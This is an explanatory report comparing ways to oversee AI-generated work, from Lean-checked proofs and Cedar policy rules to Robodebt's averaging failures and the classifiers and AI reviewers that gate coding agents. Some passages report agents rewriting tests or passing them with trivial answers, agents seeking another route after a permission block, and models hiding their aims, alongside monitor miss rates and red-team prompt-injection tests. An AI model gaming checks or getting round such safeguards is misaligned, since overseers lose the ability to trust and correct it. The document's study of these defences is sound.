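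While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was faulty, which exposed 38 specification errors across nine projects. One specification required a function to accept the character "=", while another required the function to reject it, and a manual review had missed the contradiction. Without help, provers can find such contradictions but not the consistent yet wrong specifications that worry Ghanem.

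### What people still read in checked mathematics

Mathematics shows most clearly what is left for people to read, because agents now write proofs far too long for anyone to review. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is about 13 million lines long. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

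A sceptic has to read little more than that line. The proof uses 29,511 theorems, many about objects that only specialists understand. If an agent had defined one of those objects in a nonstandard way, the result would still stand, because Lean checks every step down to the final statement, which is about whole numbers and powers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that a program compared this statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and found that they match.

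A sceptic should also check what the proof assumes. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm got Lean to accept a bogus proof of a few lines. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or by running a compiled program. When one text-handling function was given an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty text but the compiled program returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

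The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs. The bogus proof used the command `native_decide`, which accepts a compiled program's result, so trusting the proof also requires trusting the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days of the report. Readers can detect the command by listing the assumptions behind a theorem in Lean, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard assumptions. Ye and colleagues applied the same test in Vero and rejected 368 results, most because of this command.

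Some theorems are harder to state than Fermat's. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The theorem compares two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

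The proof comes with 73,000 lines of Lean. To know what those lines prove, a reader has to check the formal definitions of a calculation, its size and the permanent. If the definition of a calculation mistakenly left out multiplication, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would still accept it. The type of number matters too. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 points out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that in some number systems plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A correct theorem about the permanent has to exclude those systems.

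A month earlier, one paper did differ from its formal statement. Both companies had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long it takes to solve conditions like those on x and y above when there are very many variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean theorem describes a slightly slower method than the one in its paper, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean statement with its paper, and kept the file with the statement short so that a person could compare them too.

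Writing a good statement of what is to be proved can take a lot of work. The company Succinct used Claude to verify its own research, and its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. The total human time was one to two times what it took to write the research paper, compared with the usual ten times.

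Machine checking also doesn't help people understand a proof. In a dialogue on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow says that mathematicians mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other theorems. Similarly, a software team that merges proved code without reading it loses the knowledge that code review spreads.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious version of this position would extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell propose that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then produce a certificate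 that the system meets the specification in that model.

For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how lines heat up under load and how demand varies. The specification might limit the risk of a major blackout to one in a million per year. Anyone could check the certificate without understanding the neural network that runs the grid.

Andrew Dickson objected later that year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. Engineers can describe a transformer well enough, but many of the dangers people fear most from AI involve human bodies and societies, which nobody has modeled with the necessary precision. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. The SPARK project's proofs had the same problem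 on a small scale. They didn't model time, so they couldn't rule out a timing leak.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for a range of possible behaviours and attach probabilities to them, so the certificate gives an upper limit on risk instead of guaranteeing safety. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler, safer controller when they diverge. They also point out that aviation and nuclear power already depend on quantitative safety estimates for systems that nobody can model perfectly.

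The reply works well for a power grid, where physics limits what can happen and a safe fallback exists. It is much weaker for an AI that advises patients or negotiates contracts. A model that covered everything people might do in response would include some terrible outcomes after almost any advice, so the verifier could approve very little. The verifier could approve more with a narrower model, but someone would have to judge whether the omitted possibilities are safe to ignore.

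## The case for fixed rules and a traceable record

Administrators, compliance officers and safety engineers usually ask for less than a proof. They want an organisation to decide once, publicly, how it will handle each kind of case, apply that decision equally to everyone, and keep a record of how it reached each result.

Supporters of fixed rules object to case-by-case approval mainly because it is inconsistent. Two benefits officers can read the same file and reach different answers, and neither may be able to explain why afterwards. If the office publishes a rule, people know in advance how it will treat them, and lawyers can object before the rule affects anyone. A bad rule also produces the same error every time, so the office can look for all the affected cases and correct them together.

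### Tracing each output to a requirement

Engineers often lay out a trace-back as a matrix. Suppose the online shop gives its coding agent three requirements, and the agent returns a change with three parts. The developer lists the requirements down the side and the parts along the top, then marks each cell where the part serves the requirement.

| Requirement | Date function | Holiday list | Address log |
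|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery day is order day plus transit days | ✓ | | |
| No deliveries on public holidays | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Email the customer if the date changes | | | |

The bottom row is empty because the agent never wrote the email, and the last column is empty because nobody asked for code that stores customers' addresses. That code could be left over from debugging or a privacy breach, and someone should find out which. A program can find both gaps by checking for empty rows and columns, with no information about dates or emails.

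The program can't check whether the marks are right. An agent that fills in its own matrix may mark the holiday list as complete when the list stops at last year. Like a diff, the matrix also omits anything else the agent did, such as uploading a customer list.

Civil aviation deals with false entries in a traceable record by adding tests. Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that regulators accept as a basis for certification. They trace aircraft system requirements to software requirements, then to more detailed requirements, and finally to the source code, with links in both directions. They also trace every requirement to its tests and every test to its result. Then they run those tests and measure which parts of the code ran. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

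The work required depends on how much harm a failure could do. If a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If it would have no effect on safety, the standard sets no objectives. Developers sometimes need a requirement that no higher-level requirement calls for, such as how often to read a sensor. They must pass these "derived" requirements to the people who assess the aircraft's safety. Otherwise, someone could add an unrequested feature just by writing a requirement for it.

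People still review much of the material produced under DO-178C, and for the most critical software some of the reviewers must be independent of the developers. The standard is a good precedent for keeping a record that an outsider can check, but not for removing human reviewers.

### Rules that a machine applies to an agent

Policy as code means turning a written policy into machine-readable rules that permit or refuse each request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a system for AI agents and released it for general use in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request before it reaches the tool.

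In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that an agent can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits because it can misunderstand its instructions or follow malicious ones hidden in material it reads. AWS accepts that human approval "will always have a role", but expects approval fatigue if a company makes it the main control.

Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may operate, for refunds of "$500 or less". A simplified version of the rule looks like this:

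```
permit (
  principal == User::"John",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount < 500 };
```

Suppose an agent working for John asks to refund $450. The user, the action and the amount all match a rule, so the gateway lets the request through. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, so it would refuse the same request from an agent working for someone else. Administrators can also write `forbid` rules, which override every `permit`, so they can stop all refunds in an emergency without having to find each permission.

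Now suppose John's agent asks to refund exactly $500. The written requirement allows this, but the rule uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", so the gateway blocks the refund. The rule would raise this false alarm for every $500 refund. AWS's documentation contained this mismatch in April 2026.

AWS also provides a tool that looks for mistakes in rules. It translates them into formulas and can prove that a rule permits everything, permits nothing or conflicts with another rule. It can also compare two versions of a rule. In one of AWS's examples, a discount for bulk orders excludes limited editions, and someone changes the exclusion to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the tool reports that the new version is more permissive, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. These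 proofs are possible partly because Cedar omits features such as loops and, as AWS's *Limitations* notes, all but the simplest text matching. The tool wouldn't flag the refund rule, though, since "less than $500" is a sensible limit for a company that wants it.

A rule is also only as reliable as the information it receives. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the agent can't alter, but the agent supplies the size of the order. Similarly, the gateway can confirm that the agent requested a $450 refund, but not whether the customer returned the goods.

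An agent could also split a $900 refund into two of $450. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes newer rules that take earlier actions into account, written in an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. They can cap a running total, or permit a share sale only if someone approved it within the past hour. But they only track actions within one session. Starting a new session resets the total to zero, and the software that calls the gateway controls when that happens.

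A separate AWS product checks what a chatbot tells people. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a company uploads a policy document, and the system extracts logical rules from it. A report links each rule to the statements it came from, so the company can trace the rules as well as the answers. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into logic, and the system checks it against the rules.

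A "valid" result covers only what the rules have variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. The result may be "valid" if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks don't block anything, so the company has to decide what to do with each finding. And because a language model does the translating, relying on the result also means trusting that model to translate correctly.

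### What a rule settles in advance

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against policies that permit transfers "when the amount is reasonable" and suggests "less than $10,000" instead. Lawyers would call "reasonable" a standard and "less than $10,000" a rule.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules and standards differ in when someone works out what the law requires. A lawmaker does this for a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or official does it for a standard afterwards, one case at a time. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply, so they are the better investment when the same situation comes up often. Suppose the shop spends $50,000 researching, writing and testing a refund rule, and having a person judge a refund costs $20 in time. If both make equally costly mistakes, the rule is cheaper after 2,500 refunds.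 An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day reaches that number within three days.

Kaplow also thought people were too quick to call rules crude. A rule can have as many exceptions as its author is willing to work out, but critics often compare a simple rule with a sophisticated standard. On this view, an agency that applies a crude rule to hundreds of thousands of people should have put more work into writing it.

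However, more effort can't remove every gap. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty about borderline cases "open texture". Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever wrote the park rule was thinking about peace and quiet and never weighed it against children's enjoyment of a toy, so someone has to make that choice when the toy car turns up.

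A park keeper would probably notice that there is a choice to make, while a program returns an answer based on whatever its programmer took "vehicle" to mean. One safeguard is to refuse anything that no rule covers, as Cedar does, and have a person review the refusals. That works well enough for refunds, where a wrong refusal usually means a delay, but much worse for welfare payments, where it can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

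### Two systems that followed the wrong rule

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia sought to recover welfare overpayments through a scheme that became notorious as Robodebt. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals employers had reported for longer periods, often a year. The scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Anyone who couldn't explain the difference received a demand for repayment.

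Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's record covers the whole year, the scheme divides A$26,000 by 26.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefits claimed | No | Yes |
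| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$1,000 |

The scheme has now counted A$13,000 of undeclared income that doesn't exist. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the false debt is A$6,500. Averaging also understates the person's earnings in the first half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the debt because they claimed no benefit then.

Something similar happened to Ms H, a woman described in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Richard Glenn was Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. Ms H left a job in November 2010 and claimed benefits, but the tax data recorded her as working there all year. The department demanded A$5,874.53. A compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that the tax data was right. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

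Officers had previously used averaging only after trying every other way to get the real figures, including asking employers for payroll records. Under the new scheme, the department stopped asking employers and used averages whenever people didn't supply the figures themselves. It had been investigating about 20,000 cases a year, and it planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. Officers did the averaging by hand until the online system was ready, but this gave no protection because they had to follow the same rule.

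In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Yet an auditor could have traced any of the scheme's debts to a tax record and a formula, and found that the system had applied the formula correctly.

The formula made sense only for people with steady earnings. Social policy researcher Peter Whiteford examined the department's data for the inquiry. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, only about 3% to 10% of recipients, depending on the payment, had a stable income over a year.

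Michigan had a similar failure with MiDAS, a computer system that handled unemployment claims and accused people of fraud. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The computer had decided 40,195 of the cases alone, and the agency reversed 85% of those. It had passed the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. That comes to roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70% of all the cases. (A figure of 93% also circulates, but it comes from an earlier review of only some cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.)

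Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't meant to cheat. MiDAS had treated overpayments as fraud without good evidence of intent. In other cases it repeated Robodebt's mistake by counting wages that employers had reported quarterly against weeks in which the person hadn't earned them. The reversal rate was lower for cases that an investigator saw, which suggests that human review helped, though those cases may have been stronger to begin with. More than two in five of the findings in those cases were still wrong.

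### Legal review, trial runs and appeals

Defenders of fixed rules can fairly say that Robodebt didn't meet their conditions. They want rules made in public, but Glenn found that the online system didn't clearly tell people that it averaged their income. They also want lawyers to examine a rule before it takes effect. Lawyers examined this one, but government departments ignored their advice.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts the inquiry's finding that the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging was unlawful, but that the 2015 Cabinet proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office in 2017. That year, Glenn examined the scheme's rules and was satisfied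 that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had.

The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law should go to ministers with the proposal, and that agencies should open their automated rules to independent experts. This would make bad advice harder to hide, but it only helps if someone asks the legal question. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a different averaging method that the welfare agency also used where the law didn't permit it.

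In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 70% of cases led to a debt, the average debt was A$2,546, and only 2% of people appealed. None of those figures shows whether the debts were correct. Nor does the fact that half of the people who contacted the department accepted the tax office's figures. A casual security guard in Glenn's report later accepted his annual total because it was correct, without realising that the department would spread it evenly. His debt of A$3,777 was reduced to zero. Only eight of the pilot's appeals had been decided when the department wrote up the results, and seven of those had changed the outcome, mostly by small amounts.

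The department could have run a better trial by averaging the income in old cases where officers had already obtained payroll records, then counting the false debts that resulted. AWS offers a comparable test for agents, a log-only mode that records the decisions a new temporal rule would have produced without enforcing them. Someone still has to know what the right decisions were to judge the rule from that log.

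Appeals are the weakest of the three safeguards, because they help only the people who appeal unless the agency changes the rule. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. In Australia, tribunals struck down averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme still continued until 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing tribunal rulings to senior officials and a public register of the important ones. The Australian Government accepted its recommendations, at least in principle.

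In 2020, the Australian government gave in and decided to cancel every debt that relied on averaging. It did not have to judge each person's case afresh, because it had used one rule for everyone. Michigan could not do the same, because fraud depends on what each person intended. Compensation in Australia has taken much longer. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a settlement under which the government will pay another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

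## The case for automated tests, AI reviewers and quick reversal

A software team can often withdraw a bad change within minutes of noticing it, whereas the Australian government took years to undo Robodebt. The team can therefore let a few more errors through. Some teams now run several imperfect automated checks on each change, release it to a small group first, and undo it if something breaks. These teams require human approval only for the changes that seem most dangerous.

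Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team works this way because whether a person read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. In the online shop, a test will always catch a function that adds the transit time twice. A function that becomes very slow under Christmas traffic may look fine to any reader, but a simulation of heavy traffic will expose it. A person is sometimes the right check, because only someone who knows about the warehouse's Sunday deliveries will notice that the code skips them.

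The team wants to save human time, including time spent repairing what bad code breaks. Skipping a ten-minute review saves no time if it leads to an hour of repairs. The team therefore tracks how often it reverts (undoes) changes and how often incidents occur, because a rise in either rate means it hasn't saved any time.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, criticised human approval more directly in an interview with The Register in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he said that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do the job well at first, then adequately, and soon poorly. He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

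Brandwine concluded that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". This is a weaker claim than saying that having one makes a system less safe. The stronger claim could still be true where a company relies on the approval, for example by giving an agent wider access because someone is supposedly watching it. Brandwine would instead ban destructive actions outright, cap what each agent may do, and narrow its permissions for each task. Amazon hasn't abandoned human approval, though. It planned senior sign-offs in March, and AWS still lists a person's approval of pull requests among its controls on code that reaches customers.

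### Replacing the permission prompt

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without the classifier's approval because these actions change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder, since the developer can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier judges all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Auto mode also ignores saved rules that would let the agent run almost anything, such as a rule allowing every Python command.

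The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could cause the classifier to make a bad decision by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Removing all this also removes some useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

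The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier then compares the action with what the user asked for. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches the whole team shares.

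Claude Code's auto mode blocks some actions even if the user asks for them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), these hard denials cover sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and companies can add others. A user who still wants to take a blocked action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, a hard denial works only if the classifier recognises the action as a leak. Fixed controls outside the agent, which AWS recommends as the starting point, don't depend on that judgement. For example, a firewall can block a website whatever the purpose of the visit.

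When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Brandwine has found that an agent does much better when the reason given is that deleting a database would disrupt customers than when it is only that the agent lacks permission. In the second case, the agent may look for another way to delete the database. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running unattended, it stops.

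To limit false alarms, the classifier works in two passes. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, then a second reasons through whatever was blocked and releases what looks harmless. Anthropic tested an early version on its employees' ordinary work, on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
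|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 | 850 | 40 |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass makes auto mode bearable to use, but it more than doubles the miss rate on real overreaching actions. The 17% miss rate represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each prompt carefully.

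### How well the classifiers hold up

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic had the AI safety company Apollo Research attack it for two weeks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that got through. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether the agent was about to send code to a public or a private repository. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks it had not shared.

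On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence that the improvement will carry over to new attacks. Anthropic also warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

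Another of Anthropic's tests is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. The company Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that Claude would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

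Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This agrees with an experiment in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also exclude sessions the system didn't flag.

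OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on fixed limits. It normally works in a sandbox, a closed area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. It has to ask before doing anything else. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use.

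| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex acted inside the sandbox, without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved the request | 713 |
| The reviewer denied it and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denied it and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have received 720 prompts instead of three questions. The proportions depend on the work and on how a company sets up the sandbox, and they don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI tested the reviewer on real requests that users had already approved, and the reviewer approved about 99% of them. That is good evidence that it rarely interrupts people without cause, but little evidence of how it handles dangerous requests.

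OpenAI mostly used artificial cases to test the reviewer on dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes, and 99.3% of those in which planted instructions tried to make Codex run an attacker's code or send data out. If it also catches 90% of dangerous requests in real use, and all seven denials were right, it let through about one dangerous action in the 10,000. It is much harder to establish whether the artificial cases resemble real ones.

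Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could send a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Fixed rules limit some of that damage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes network rules that let Codex reach familiar sites, block others (including Pastebin, a site for publishing text) and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

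OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a user who disagrees with a denial can approve that one action for one retry. The reviewer then assesses the action again, counting the user's approval as evidence, but can still refuse if company policy forbids the action.

### Software that nobody reads

An AI team at StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access which systems, has gone further than most. In February 2026 the company's co-founder Justin McCarthy published the team's rules, which say that humans must neither write nor review code. The programmer Simon Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, remarks in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that security software is the last thing one would expect a company to build from unreviewed AI code.

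People at StrongDM decide what the software should do and which situations it must handle, and agents do the rest. At first the agents tried to pass ordinary tests, but they took shortcuts. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that a program can pass a narrow test by always answering "true", without doing anything useful. An agent can also rewrite a test to match its faulty code if both are in the same place.

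The team therefore switched to what it calls scenarios, which describe how someone would use the software from start to finish. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a shared folder, get a manager's approval and open the folder. The team often hides scenarios from the coding agents, much as a teacher keeps exam questions from students. The agents run the software through each scenario many times, and a language model judges whether the user would be satisfied. The satisfaction score is the share of runs judged satisfactory.

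A score suits software that includes a language model, because its behavior may vary slightly between runs. But an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 100 scenarios 50 times each, and 4,900 of the 5,000 runs are satisfactory, for a score of 98%. The 100 failures could be minor annoyances scattered across many scenarios, or two scenarios that fail every time. If one of those two is "an employee who leaves the company loses access", the product isn't fit to sell. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that no industry standard sets how high a satisfaction score should be. For access control, a team would need to set separate minimums for the scenarios that matter most.

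Running thousands of scenarios an hour against real services such as Slack and Google Drive would be expensive, and the services would probably block the traffic as abuse, so StrongDM's agents built imitations of six services. Willison understood that the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responds as the service does. The team also required each imitation to work with the software that developers commonly use to connect to the real service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* adds that the team compares each imitation with the real service until it finds no more differences.

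The imitations let the team test dangerous failures that it could not risk on a live service, but they are only as accurate as the documentation and the team's comparisons. If Slack changes how it handles deleted accounts, software that worked with the imitation may fail with Slack itself.

McCarthy's account has no figures for faults, outages or security flaws, so it can't show whether the method is as safe as human review. Willison saw working demonstrations three months after the three-person team started, which is impressive but is evidence only of speed. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison puts that at about $20,000 a month per engineer and doubts that many businesses could afford it.

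### When the Claude Code team asks a person

The Claude Code team has kept human approval for some changes and publishes more about its results. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and each change goes through several layers of checks.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't seen the work so far reviews the diff |
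| Automated review | The full set of tests must pass; some agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding; a separate review covers security |
| Approval | A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two |
| Merge | The tests run again on the latest version of the code |
| After the merge | Anthropic's employees use the change first, then a growing share of customers; the team can switch it off or revert it |

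Each layer misses some errors, and the team relies on the layers missing different ones. If three checks each miss 30% of errors independently, only 2.7% of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 30% get through. Every AI reviewer in this process is a Claude model, so the real figure may be closer to 30% than one would expect from the number of layers.

Some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier's result. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a post by a developer who uses a similar process, they include the billing code, the automatic updater and the settings that control the tests. These exceptions are sensible because a billing error takes customers' money, a broken updater could stop customers from receiving the fix, and a change to the test settings could switch off the other checks.

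Anthropic sells a version of this arrangement. Its *Claude Approvals* explains that a company writes a policy saying how many people must approve changes to each part of its code and where Claude may approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. The system reads the policy from the main version of the code, so an agent can't loosen the rules for its own change by editing the policy in the same pull request. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* points out that a bot's approval can count towards the required total on GitHub, so a company that wants a person's approval has to require it explicitly.

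The team also had to limit how many times its agents review a change, because one change went through more than fifty rounds of review and repair overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns each past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a new prompt or model only if it scores better on those tests. The tests guard against old mistakes, but they can't measure how the reviewer handles errors of a kind nobody has noticed yet.

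From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, reverting 5% of 1,000 changes in June would mean 50 reverts, while reverting 3% of 2,000 in September would mean 60. Customers are affected by the total number of faults, so a team that ships much faster needs a much lower fault rate to keep that total from rising.

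The improvement may also have had other causes. Anthropic released better models during those months, and better models write better code even under the same review process. The team can also deal with a bad change by switching a feature off or by "fixing forward", which means merging a repair on top of the fault, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. If the team came to prefer these methods during the summer, the revert rate would have fallen with no change in quality.

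The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, so for many changes nobody independent of the work will see the code. Review will also do less to keep people informed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team has a complete mental model of the code. That may not matter while Claude can explain the code, but it will matter a great deal in an incident that Claude also misunderstands.

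AI review also costs money. When Anthropic launched its code reviewer in March 2026, a review typically cost $15 to $25, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A programmer who costs an employer $100 an hour can work for about 12 minutes for $20, so a person may well be cheaper for a one-line fix. The saving comes mainly from large batches of changes and from not having to wait for someone to be free. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic began testing Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in November. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes how an agent on the Claude Code team can fix a problem that a reviewer found before the author returns to the change.

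### What Intercom's revert rates compare

Intercom, which makes customer service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents drive more than 93% of the changes to its two main codebases, and that its approval agent accepts about 19% of all changes without a human reviewer. In the first four weeks after a pilot, 497 changes from Claude reached customers without human approval.

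The approval agent consists of several smaller agents. One checks whether the description of the problem makes sense, another checks whether the change matches that description, and others look for logic errors, safety problems and known bad practices. They also trace the effects of a change through the rest of the code. In a trial on old changes, the agent flagged a one-line text change that looked harmless. The engineers assumed the agent was wrong, then found that the new text contradicted a rule that the software enforced elsewhere. A human reviewer would probably have noticed this only if they had recently worked on that rule.

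Intercom then compared how often it had to revert changes.

| | Written by AI | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (the servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
| Frontend (what users see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

Intercom takes these large differences as evidence that its approval agent's standards are at least as high as human reviewers'. But the table compares changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. If agents write 93% of the changes and the approval agent accepts 19%, people still approve about four in five of the changes that agents write. Most of the AI-written code in the first column probably had a human approver, so its low revert rate could equally support human approval.

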